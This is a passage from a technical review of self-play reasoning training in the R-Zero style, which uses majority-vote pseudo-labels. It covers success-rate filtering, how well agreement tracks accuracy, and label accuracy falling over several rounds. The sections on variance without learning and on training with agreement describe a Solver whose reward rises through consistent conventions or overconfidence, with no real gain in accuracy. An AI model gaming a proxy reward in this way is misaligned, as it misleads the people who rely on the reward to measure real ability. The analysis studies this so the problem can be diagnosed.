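for questions with accuracy below 25% or above 75%. The ratio falls to zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

This is a good argument against the extremes, but the theorem doesn't cover the middle. The formula in the proof allows a ratio as high as 276 at 50% accuracy with 24 rollouts, and that limit is too loose to locate a peak. In the analysis, an update has a guaranteed average improvement only if the ratio is above 1. With 24 rollouts, the theorem rules out a ratio above 1 only for questions with accuracy below about 1% or above about 99%. In September 2025, the group added a notice to the preprint that it contains an issue under investigation and that its results may change.

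Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate a speed instead of a limit, using a much simpler model. It has one question, one right and one wrong answer, and a single adjustable number that sets the odds between them. GRPO moves this number at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A small change in the number then changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. When the rewards are always correct, accuracy therefore rises at a rate proportional to

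[p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

The rate peaks at one half and is about a fifth as high at 10% or 90%. Rad and colleagues use p for the probability of a wrong answer, but the formula is symmetric, so the result is the same. (Most of their work concerns noisy rewards.)

In this model, a starting accuracy of 50% is best for a single small update, but not for a longer period of practice. The amount of training that raises accuracy from 30% to 70% would raise it from 50% to only about 83%. That is a gain of 33 points instead of 40, because progress slows as accuracy approaches 100%. If the same questions stay in use for many updates, a starting accuracy somewhat below 50% is better.

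The model also doesn't cover how learning one question affects performance on others. A Solver could quickly learn to answer the restaurant bill question and still leave out the appetizer in the next problem. Training is useful mainly because practice on some questions improves answers to others, and p alone can't predict by how much.

### Experiments with different success rates

The idea of practising at intermediate difficulty is much older than these formulas. Bae and colleagues connect it to the zone of proximal development, a theory from education about tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for a learner. Gu and colleagues describe earlier reinforcement-learning methods that choose tasks by the agent's chance of success, including ProCuRL, which uses a second network to estimate that chance. This history makes the idea plausible, but Zhang, Mei and colleagues note that curriculum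 learning has worked very well in some areas of machine learning and brought little benefit in others.

Bae and colleagues tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using maths problems with known answers. At each update, the model attempted each question 16 times, and a program kept only the questions whose success rate fell in a chosen range, replacing the rest so that every update used 16 questions. The scores below are averages over five maths benchmarks.

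| Success rate of the questions kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Any | 26.3 |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 27.3 |
| 10–90% | 28.4 |
| 20–80% | 29.8 |
| 30–70% | 30.1 |
| 40–60% | 29.9 |
| Above 40%, including 100% | 23.8 |
| Below 60%, including 0% | 25.8 |

Scores improved as the range narrowed to about 20–80%, then barely changed. The three narrowest ranges differed by less than 0.67 points, the amount one extra correct answer on the 30-problem AIME would add to the five-benchmark average. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.8 with the 30–70% range and 39.6 without a filter.

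All the ranges that helped were centred on one half. Bae and colleagues didn't try a range such as 20–40%, so the experiment is better evidence for removing both extremes than for choosing one half. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Removing only the questions with no correct rollouts lowered the score to 24.9, and removing only those with no wrong rollouts lowered it to 24.2. Removing both raised it to 27.3. The theory doesn't explain this pattern, because neither kind of question gives a signal about correctness.

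With the narrowest range, the model needed fewer than half as many updates to beat the best validation result of unfiltered training, but it had to attempt many more questions to fill each batch, which could make training slower overall.

Keeping the success rates up to date mattered more. When Bae and colleagues measured them only once, with the starting model, and kept questions in the 20–80% range, the score was 26.3, no better than with no filter. Measuring the rates throughout training raised the score to 29.8.

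Shi and colleagues varied the desired success rate. Their method, AdaRFT, gives every problem a fixed difficulty score, based on 128 attempts by a separate model, and trains on the problems closest to a target difficulty. It raises the target when the average reward is above the desired success rate and lowers it when the average is below. They report that a desired rate of one half consistently worked best. This is more direct evidence for one half, although AdaRFT controls the average success rate over a batch, not the rate for each question.

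SPEED-RL tests a way to avoid very easy and very hard questions with less computation. The model first answers each question a few times, and it generates the rest of its 24 answers only if the first few include both right and wrong ones. Across two Qwen2.5-Math models and several training sets, this method reached a given accuracy 3.3 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 1.1 to 6.1 times. Part of the speedup comes from not finishing sets of answers that would probably have been useless for training.

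The number of first answers affects which questions pass. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time passes about 34% of the time with four first answers and 57% with eight. When Zhang, Mei and colleagues increased the number from four to eight, the success rates of the chosen questions moved away from one half, the gradients became smaller and learning slowed.

### When a predicted half is misleading

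Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so some methods predict a question's difficulty from its text before the model attempts it. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL) trains a second network to predict the success rate, p, and chooses questions with predictions near 50%. Goldilocks RL instead trains its network to predict √(p(1 − p)), using the standard deviation of the rewards in groups the model has already completed.

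If the true success rate were known, both methods would choose the same questions. But suppose the network can't tell ten questions apart, and the model always solves five of them and never solves the other five. The best prediction of the success rate is 50% for each one, yet none of them gives any signal. Mahrooghi and colleagues express this as

expected reward variance = μ(1 − μ) − τ²,

where μ is the average success rate of the questions that look alike to the network, and τ² is the variance of their success rates. In the example, μ(1 − μ) and τ² are both 0.25, so the expected reward variance is zero.

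The comparison uses OpenMathReasoning, a collection of more than 3 million problems. All three columns show accuracy on held-out problems after GRPO training with 16 rollouts per question.

| Model | Random questions | PCL | Goldilocks RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 40.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
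| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 50.6 | 52.6 |

Choosing questions with a predicted 50% success rate did worse than choosing at random for four of the five models. On Qwen2.5-7B, PCL kept the average reward closer to one half than Goldilocks RL did, but more of its groups had identical rewards. On a smaller set of about 50,000 problems, PCL beat random choice for two of the five models, while Goldilocks RL beat random choice for all five, by 0.3 to 4.5 points.

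R-Zero avoids this mistake because the Solver answers every question before the program calculates the Challenger's reward. This requires ten rollouts for each question, including questions that never reach the training set.

Actor-Curator, a method from Gu and colleagues, tries to measure learning directly. After each update, it compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each rollout. A question scores highly if the update made its correct rollouts more likely and its wrong ones less likely. A small network then learns to choose questions with high scores. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the best accuracy within 100 updates on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, was 62.1% with Actor-Curator, 57.2% with PCL and 44.7% with random questions. On ARC-1D, a set of pattern puzzles, the figures were 36.4%, 26.4% and 26.7%, in the same order. Random choice did best on MATH-500,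 with 83.0% against 81.0% for Actor-Curator and 79.8% for PCL.

PCL's results don't show whether one half is a good target, because its predictions may be poor. In a more telling test, Gu and colleagues replaced the improvement score with the mean absolute advantage, which peaks at one half, and performance fell. In their experiments, at least, variation in the reward was a weaker guide than a direct estimate of improvement.

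### Replacing correctness with agreement

In R-Zero, the majority answer replaces the answer key. Let s be the share of rollouts that agree with the majority, written p in R-Zero's formula for the uncertainty reward. The Solver's reward then has variance s(1 − s), its mean absolute advantage is 2√(s(1 − s)), and a group of G rollouts carries no signal with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. The earlier derivations still hold because they depend only on how often a rollout earns a reward of 1, not on whether its answer is correct.

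The Challenger's uncertainty reward is u = 1 − 2|s − 1/2|. A little algebra gives

s(1 − s) = u(2 − u)/4.

As u rises from 0 to 1, the variance rises steadily from 0 to 0.25, so both rank questions in the same order. At 70% agreement, for example, u is 0.6 and the variance is 0.21. Apart from sampling error and the repetition penalty, the Challenger gets the highest reward for the questions on which the Solver's own reward varies most. This is the best justification for the uncertainty reward, and it doesn't depend on the bound on D.

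The training signal is strongest when half of the rollouts agree on the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the wrong answer, 96, wins the vote on the restaurant bill with half of the rollouts, the uncertainty reward and the variance are both at their maximum, and the strong signal pushes the Solver toward 96.

The bound in R-Zero's appendix has the same limitation. With a majority-vote reward, the "best policy" in the formula is the one that gives the majority answer more often, even if that answer is 96. Agreement must therefore track accuracy for the uncertainty reward to find questions the model answers correctly about half the time.

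### Variance without learning

The main objection to using variance is that it can be high when there is nothing to learn. For example, if a program tosses a coin after each rollout and rewards the model for having guessed the result, accuracy is 50% and the variance is at its maximum. But correct and wrong rollouts differ only by luck, so their average gradients are the same and the average update is zero. In the formula from Goldilocks RL, the first factor is at its maximum and the second is zero.

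A majority vote makes the problem worse. Suppose the restaurant bill question leaves out the tip percentage. The Solver uses 15% in half its rollouts and answers $103.50, and uses 20% in the other half and answers $108. The question has no correct answer, but it still earns the full uncertainty reward. If $108 wins the vote, every rollout that uses 20% gets a positive advantage and every one that uses 15% gets a negative one. The two groups differ consistently in the tip they use, so the updates don't cancel out as they did with the coin. The Solver learns to use a 20% tip, and its reward rises even though its arithmetic is no better.

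This happens only when the guesses concentrate on a few answers. If all ten rollouts give different amounts, R-Zero's filter rejects the question. An unanswerable question with two plausible answers easily passes the filter, and the program can't distinguish it from a good question that the Solver solves half the time.

Actor-Curator measures improvement instead of variance. Doing so would remove the coin-toss question, because a model can't get better at guessing a coin toss, but it wouldn't remove the question with the missing tip if the reward still came from a majority vote. The new model would answer 108 more often than the old one, and the program would count that as improvement.

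## When does agreement measure difficulty?

The agreement share equals true accuracy when the Solver's most common answer is correct. This requires the question to have a single correct answer and the program to count different ways of writing it as the same answer. It also helps if the wrong answers differ from one another. Researchers have found that agreement predicts correctness well in ordinary mathematics but poorly on hard multiple-choice science questions.

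### Why agreement can't be lower than accuracy

Suppose the Solver could answer a question an unlimited number of times. Let p be its true accuracy and w the share of attempts that give the most common wrong answer. The agreement share s is the larger of the two:

s = max(p, w).

So s is never less than p, which means agreement can make a question look easier than it is, but not harder. A question at half agreement is therefore on the frontier or beyond it.

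The formula also shows why agreement measures accuracy better when wrong answers are scattered. Agreement exceeds accuracy only when w is larger than p, and the difference is w − p. If no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of attempts, agreement is at most 10 points too high. A Solver that is right 30% of the time would then have exactly 30% agreement.

This assumes that the program counts equivalent answers as the same. Suppose the Solver gets the restaurant bill right on 80% of its attempts, but writes "108" in half of those and "108 dollars" in the other half. A program that compares the text finds only 40% agreement, so the question looks much harder than it is. Questions with several correct answers can also look harder than they are. Asked for a prime number between 10 and 20, a Solver could give 11, 13, 17 and 19 equally often and be right every time, with only 25% agreement. If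 a question has no correct answer, like the bill without a tip percentage, the program still calculates an agreement share, but that share can't reflect accuracy.

### Same reward, different accuracy

The table shows six possible distributions of a Solver's answers. The agreement and reward values are for unlimited answers. The last column gives the chance that the majority answer among ten is correct, if the program breaks ties at random.

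| The Solver's answers | Agreement | True accuracy | Uncertainty reward | Most common answer | Vote of ten is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 50%, the rest scattered | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | Correct | 99% |
| Correct 50%, one wrong answer 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | Tie | 50% |
| Correct 30%, one wrong answer 50%, the rest scattered | 0.5 | 30% | 1 | Wrong | 24% |
| Correct 0%, one wrong answer 50%, the rest scattered | 0.5 | 0% | 1 | Wrong | 0% |
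| One wrong answer 95% | 0.95 | 5% or less | 0.1 | Wrong | About 0% |
| No answer above 10% (ten answers at 10% each) | 0.1 | 10% or less | 0.2 | Ten-way tie | 10% or less |

The first four questions all earn the full reward, but the Solver's accuracy on them ranges from 50% to zero. A program could distinguish some of them by also counting the second most common answer, which is rare in the first question and as common as the most common answer in the second. But if the remaining answers are scattered, the program would need an answer key to tell whether the answer given 50% of the time is correct, because the counts look the same either way.

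When 95% of the Solver's attempts give the same wrong answer, the question looks like one the Solver has nearly mastered. The Challenger receives a reward of only 0.1 for it, so training moves the Challenger away from questions that the Solver most consistently gets wrong in the same way.

R-Zero's filter often keeps the last question, even though its agreement is only 0.1. When ten rollouts are drawn at random from ten equally likely answers, some answer nearly always appears two or three times. The average agreement share in the sample is 0.27, the average reward is 0.55, and the question passes the filter about 60% of the time. If the Solver's answers are spread evenly over a hundred values, the question passes only about 1% of the time. The filter is good at removing questions with widely scattered answers, but it often keeps questions on which the Solver guesses at random among a handful.

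### Why two-answer questions are the worst case

If a question has only two possible answers, half agreement means they are tied, and the label is equally likely to be either one. Drawing more rollouts doesn't help, because even with 10,001 of them each answer is equally likely to come out ahead. But when there are many possible answers, one with half the votes can be far ahead of the next, and ten rollouts may be enough to find it.

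A Solver that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question also splits its answers evenly, apart from sampling error, so the Challenger earns the full reward. Agreement on a two-answer question can't fall below one half, so the reward never drops when the Solver is too confused to learn. On a four-option question, random guessing gives 25% agreement and a reward of 0.5. On a question with a free numerical answer, it can bring agreement close to zero.

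A higher agreement target on two-answer questions would make the labels more stable, but not necessarily correct. At 70% agreement, the Solver's accuracy is 70% if the majority answer is correct and 30% if it is wrong.

### A wrong majority or an unlucky draw

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates the two reasons a majority answer can be wrong. The Solver may favour a wrong answer, which would then win the vote even with unlimited rollouts, or it may favour the correct answer but give a different one most often in a small sample by chance.

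Their analysis assumes two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts, m. Let ρ be the probability that one rollout is correct. The chance that the sample's majority differs from the answer the Solver really favours is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

If ρ is 0.7, the Solver is more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one. With 25 rollouts, the formula puts the chance of a wrong label at 14% at most, and the exact figure is about 2%. If ρ is 0.3, the wrong answer is more likely, and the chance of a correct label is about 2%. Adding rollouts makes the label more likely to match the Solver's more probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

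When ρ is one half, the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The uncertainty reward for a two-answer question is highest at this same value of ρ.

With more than two possible answers, the outcome of a vote depends on the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong one, not on whether ρ is above one half. In the table's third question, a wrong answer leads the correct one by 50% to 30%, so a vote of ten is correct 24% of the time and a vote of 64 only about 3%.

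Li and Long work out how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts among many questions. Most rollouts should go to questions where the correct answer leads narrowly, and few to questions where it already leads decisively or a wrong answer leads. This division requires knowing which answers are correct, because without labels a narrow lead for the correct answer looks the same as a narrow lead for a wrong one.

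Wang and colleagues accept that nobody can generally detect a wrong preference without outside information, so they try to limit the harm from unlucky draws. Their training method compares better and worse rollouts in pairs and updates the model more cautiously when the agreement share is low. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing this adjustment with a constant setting lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. Unstable votes therefore seem to matter in practice, at least with 32 rollouts. How much a wrong label harms the Solver is a separate question, because *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that errors on different questions can cancel out within a batch.

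### How well does agreement predict correctness?

The most favourable evidence comes from Zollo, Wang and Zemel's *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026). They tested nine reasoning models on two sets of maths problems, and six of them on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. For each question, they took one answer and counted how many of 100 further answers matched it.

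Zollo and colleagues then grouped the answers by agreement and compared each group's average agreement with its accuracy. The average gap was 3.7 percentage points in mathematics and 14.4 points on the other questions. The mathematics result was about as good as that of a predictor trained on correctness labels, which had a gap of 3.8 points. Across all the tests, a correct answer had higher agreement than a wrong one in about 84% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They warn that agreement can still mislead when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

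Agreement also falls as mathematics problems get harder by human standards. Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, had four small models answer each problem in the MATH training set 40 times. The number of different answers tended to rise with the problem's official difficulty level, and it was higher when the vote was wrong than when it was right. Wrong answers in mathematics therefore scatter to some extent, and the Challenger's reward depends on this.

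Agreement is a worse measure of difficulty on hard science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They came from a graduate course in which 53 participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. The questions were from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

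The correlations below are between the agreement share and whether the majority answer was correct. A value of 1 would mean that agreement ranked the questions perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help rank them. Only the second and fourth rows use the same questions.

| Model | GPQA: average agreement | GPQA: majority correct | GPQA: correlation | AIME: average agreement | AIME: majority correct | AIME: correlation |
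|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

Agreement was a better guide to difficulty on AIME than on GPQA for every model. The answer format probably explains part of this, because wrong answers can be spread over a thousand whole numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA. Ding shuffled the order of the options and found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from their position rather than from how hard the question was.

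Even when answers are numerical, agreement may not measure difficulty reliably. GPT-4.1's average agreement on AIME was 0.46, close to the Challenger's target, but its majority answer was correct on only 17% of the questions. Agreement can therefore far exceed accuracy when the problems are too hard for the model, though an average of 0.46 doesn't mean that agreement was near one half on every question.

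On GPQA, agreement was most misleading for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less and were slightly more accurate. When it was told to reason step by step, its majority answer was wrong in only 28% of high-agreement cases. So the same level of agreement can come with quite different error rates for two models, or for one model with two prompts.

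*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often majority voting makes a correct answer less likely. Two small models answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions about 64 times. Voting made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions, and Llama-3-8B on 65.7%. These are essentially the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. Voting still raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

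High agreement was hardly a sign that a question was easy for Qwen or Llama. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was correct only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was correct 28.6% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama's majority answer was correct more often in its lowest-agreement group, and Bahuguna found no explanation for this. Llama's highest-agreement group probably contained few questions, so the 28.6% figure is uncertain.

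### Consistently wrong on hard tasks

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar problem in agents that search documents to answer questions. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times. Mehta measured consistency by counting the different sequences of actions an agent took, so the measure covers the agent's behaviour as well as its final answer. The agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions with at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time on questions with four or more.

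On the 36 hardest questions, consistent behaviour seemed to go with lower accuracy for three of the four models. Models behaved consistently on a hard question in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. But about 30% of those 52 were matching errors, such as the program rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". With a more forgiving comparison, consistent behaviour again went with higher accuracy.

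That leaves roughly 36 of 61 cases in which the agent was consistent and truly wrong. This partly follows from the definition, because Mehta called a question hard if the four models averaged less than 40% accuracy on it. A vote over three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 points, which is stronger evidence of consistent errors. Mehta attributes them to an early mistake, such as a bad search, that commits the agent to a wrong path and recurs from run to run.

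More capable models don't necessarily make fewer such errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's main answer was wrong and all 15 further samples repeated it. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many unanimous ones, or slightly more. So as a Solver improves, agreement may fail to reveal a growing share of its remaining errors.

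### Do wrong answers scatter?

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's GPT-4.1 data to test whether mistakes lead to different wrong answers. They kept only the sets of 50 answers in which the most common answer was wrong. They first simulated mistakes spread evenly over the wrong answers, which produced only 34–55% of the agreement in the real data.

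Then they used the other sets of answers to the same question to estimate which wrong answers the model tended to give, and repeated the simulation with those tendencies included. The simulation now reproduced 81–93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks. The participants' different prompts may explain the rest of GPT-4.1's agreement, since Zhang and colleagues ran all the open models with one fixed procedure.

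When a wrong answer wins the vote, it usually wins because the model favours that particular mistake, which is the wrong preference in Wang and colleagues' analysis. Zhang and colleagues selected cases in which the vote was wrong, so their results don't contradict Yeom and colleagues' finding that wrong answers in mathematics are more varied overall.

A correlation between agreement and accuracy over all questions depends heavily on the easy ones, where nearly every answer agrees and is correct. It could be high even if agreement were useless for comparing the difficulty of questions with agreement near one half, which the Challenger earns the most for writing.

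### What happens after training on agreement?

Most of these studies measured agreement in models that weren't being trained on it. A majority-vote reward changes the relationship between agreement and difficulty, because the Solver can raise its reward by repeating the same answer. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared two runs of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, one rewarded using TTRL's majority votes and the other using the real answers. The agreement share rose much faster with majority votes and soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at that point.

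The model's accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% when it trained on majority votes, and to 62.7% when it trained on the same questions with the real answers. With majority votes, agreement was near its maximum, but this no longer meant that the model could solve most of the problems.

Training with real answers can also cause overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes this as a structural consequence of rewarding entire rollouts for being correct. Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests that training with majority votes makes the problem worse, since agreement rose faster and accuracy rose less than with real answers. But agreement can still be a good measure of difficulty after training. Zollo and colleagues tested models that had already been trained to reason, and the models' agreement still closely matched their accuracy in mathematics.

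In a system like R-Zero, overconfidence would distort the next round of questions. The Challenger's reward depends on how often the Solver's answers agree, and the Solver has just trained to match its own majority answers. If that training raised agreement without raising accuracy, questions the Solver still gets wrong would look easier, and the Challenger would learn to ask fewer of them.

### Can several Solvers correct one model's biases?

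*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) objects that an agreement-based reward reflects the biases of a single model, so a question can look easy because it suits the Solver's biases, even if it would be difficult for another model.

The Challenger needs a measure of difficulty that depends on the Solver, because it is supposed to write questions that suit that particular model. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines difficulty without reference to any one model, by averaging the true accuracy of 15 models, but that average could point the Challenger to the wrong level. The serious objection to relying on one Solver is that agreement among its answers can't show whether it knows the answer or habitually makes the same mistake, while comparison with a second model that has different habits might.

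The evidence on whether models share their mistakes is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer to a question every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions, so a second model would have exposed most of the mistakes. Kim and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues counted only errors that both models repeated in every sample. Ding found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would predict.

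Selvendran and Zhang address this by rewarding disagreement among three solvers. The first is a Qwen3-4B Solver after one round of R-Zero. The second has the same weights but samples at a higher temperature, which makes its answers more varied. The third is Llama-3.2-3B. Each solver answers a question ten times. A program then groups mathematically equivalent answers and finds each solver's majority answer.

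The Challenger's reward is

reward = min(p, 1 − p) + 0.5 × disagreement − repetition penalty.

Here p is the agreement share over all 30 answers, so the first term is half of R-Zero's uncertainty reward. The disagreement term measures how spread out the three majority answers are. It is their entropy divided by the largest possible entropy, which gives 0 if all three match, about 0.58 if one differs from the other two, and 1 if all three differ.

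Suppose both Qwen solvers answer 96 every time and Llama answers 108 every time. With the Qwen Solver alone, all answers agree and R-Zero's reward is zero. With three solvers, p is 0.67 and the new reward is 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62, before any repetition penalty. The new reward is only 0.5 when all three solvers have the same majority answer and half of the 30 answers match it. It therefore favours questions on which each model answers consistently but the models disagree with each other.

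Selvendran and Zhang trained a Challenger with this reward for one iteration, trained a Solver on its questions, and compared that Solver with one from the first round of R-Zero.

| Benchmark | R-Zero | Three-solver reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.20 | 60.40 | +1.20 |
| AMC | 44.38 | 45.70 | +1.32 |
| Olympiad | 29.48 | 30.96 | +1.48 |
| Average of the three | 44.35 | 45.69 | +1.34 |
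| GSM8K | 89.99 | 89.39 | −0.60 |

The gains on competition mathematics are small but consistent, and Selvendran and Zhang attribute the loss on GSM8K to a shortage of routine questions in the new training set. But the comparison is weak evidence for the reward itself. The new system had one more round of Challenger training than the baseline, and the original reward might have produced a similar gain with that extra round. The new system also used about three times as many GPU-hours.

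The choice of solvers limits how well disagreement measures difficulty. Two of the three share their weights, so they will usually make the same mistakes and can outvote Llama when the program chooses a label. If all three make the same mistake, the disagreement term is zero. The solvers may also disagree only because the smaller Llama model got an easy question wrong.

The reward also seems to have encouraged questions without a clear leading answer. The average disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72 by the last batch of Challenger training. Since a two-to-one split scores 0.58, the three solvers must have had three different majority answers on at least a third of the questions, assuming that all three responded. Even the two copies of the same model disagreed on those questions, which may have been very hard or ambiguous.

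A second model can also help choose the Solver's labels. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which of its own solutions a model trains on. One keeps solutions that match the model's majority answer, and the other keeps those that match a consensus of other models. On MATH-500, majority selection gained 1.5 points and consensus selection gained 4.5, close to the 5.5 gained by using real answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage of consensus mostly disappeared. Consensus gained more on one benchmark (5.7 points to 3.7), but the majority answer gained slightly more on the other two (9.0 to 8.5 and 3.3 to 2.7).

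## Do the questions keep pace as the Solver improves?

The questions roughly keep pace for a few rounds. In R-Zero, a fixed Solver gets fewer of the later questions right, and the Solver that the Challenger trained against can solve about half of each new set. But the majority answers also become less accurate, and the Solver usually stops improving after one to three rounds.

### R-Zero's test over three rounds

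Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from the Challenger of each of the first three rounds, using Qwen3-4B. The untrained model and the Solvers from all three rounds then answered every question. Huang and colleagues treated every answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, as correct. The last column gives the label accuracy, the share of majority answers that matched GPT-4o's.

| Questions | Untrained model | Round-1 Solver | Round-2 Solver | Round-3 Solver | Label accuracy |
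|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | **48.0%** | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 52.5% | **53.0%** | 51.5% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | **45.0%** | 50.5% | 63.0% |

Each Challenger trains against the Solver from the previous round, or against the untrained model in round 1. For these pairs, shown in bold, the Solver's accuracy was 48.0%, 53.0% and 45.0%, so it continued to answer about half the questions correctly as it changed.

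Testing the same Solver on each set of questions shows whether they became harder. The round-1 Solver's accuracy fell from 59.0% on the first set to 47.0% on the third, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the Challenger was raising the "intrinsic difficulty" of its questions. But part of this fall came from the Solver's training on questions from the first Challenger, which had raised its accuracy on the first set by 11 points. It had no such training for the third set. The untrained model, which hadn't trained on any of the questions, lost only 4 points between the first set and the third, and its accuracy was highest on the second.

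Label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% to 63% over three rounds. In the third round, the Solver was rewarded for an answer that GPT-4o rejected on more than a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions, on which a majority vote is less reliable.

### How much harder did the questions become?

The figures in bold are less impressive than they look because the test used filtered questions, on which 3 to 7 of the Solver's ten answers agreed. If every majority answer were correct, that Solver's average accuracy would have to be between about 30% and 70%, whatever questions the Challenger wrote.

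The filter can also raise the difficulty by itself. As the Solver improves, it gives nearly unanimous answers to more of the easy questions, and the filter discards those questions. The training sets would therefore get harder even if the Challenger never changed, so a rise in difficulty may be only partly due to the Challenger's training.

An accuracy near 50% measured on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a margin of about 10 points. The round-1 Solver's 12-point fall and the 16-point fall in label accuracy exceed that second margin, but the untrained model's 4-point fall and the differences between the figures in bold are within it.

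GPT-4o is another source of error. If it makes more mistakes on later questions, more of the Solver's correct answers count as wrong, and both the Solver's accuracy and the label accuracy appear to fall. Human checks suggest that the fall in label accuracy is mostly real. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with R-Zero's reward and a similar filter. Another model proposed answers to 200 questions per round, and people checked every answer and corrected any that were wrong. Label accuracy fell from 83% in round 1 to 65% in round 5.

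A defective question, such as the restaurant bill without a tip percentage, can also seem hard, because no Solver can reliably match GPT-4o's answer to it. In a five-round run of R-Zero reported in *Questioning the Questions* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of a sample of 200 questions valid in the first round and only 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, it judged only 27.6% valid. At least in late rounds, then, much of the apparent difficulty may come from questions that nobody could answer.

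Wei and colleagues found that questions also became longer. Without extra guidance for the Challenger, the average length grew from 46 to 169 words over five rounds, and a fixed Solver made more errors on the later questions. In one of their examples, the Challenger adds story text without any new mathematical constraint. When they gave the Challenger a record of the Solver's recurring mistakes, the questions still became harder but stayed near 73 words after the second round. Questions can therefore get harder without getting longer, but R-Zero's reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

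Similar tests on Solvers that use tools have the same ambiguity. Xia and colleagues found that Agent0's first-round Solver had a lower pass rate on each later set of tasks, and they took this as proof of rising difficulty. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) reports a larger fall for a fixed Solver, from 71.8% to 39.4% over four stages of tasks, with eight attempts per task. But this pass rate reflects agreement among the attempts. Average accuracy can't have been much above 39.4% at the end, but it could have been just as low at the start if more of the attempts agreed on wrong answers. The paper therefore warns that the trend doesn't establish that later tasks are intrinsically harder.

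### The decline after the best round

R-Zero's gains don't continue indefinitely. Huang and colleagues ran a fourth round on three sizes of Qwen3 model and audited the labels a second time, using Google's Gemini to grade 500 questions. The table gives the accuracy of the labels in each round and the Solver's average maths score after training on them.

| Round | 0.6B: labels | 0.6B: score | 1.7B: labels | 1.7B: score | 4B: labels | 4B: score |
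|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 16.77 | – | 32.71 | – | 42.58 |
| 1 | 70.6% | **27.39** | 69.4% | 39.19 | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 27.15 | 55.2% | **39.20** | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 50.8% | 25.05 | 52.2% | 37.03 | 48.8% | **49.07** |
| 4 | 44.0% | 25.15 | 45.2% | 38.27 | 42.2% | 46.52 |

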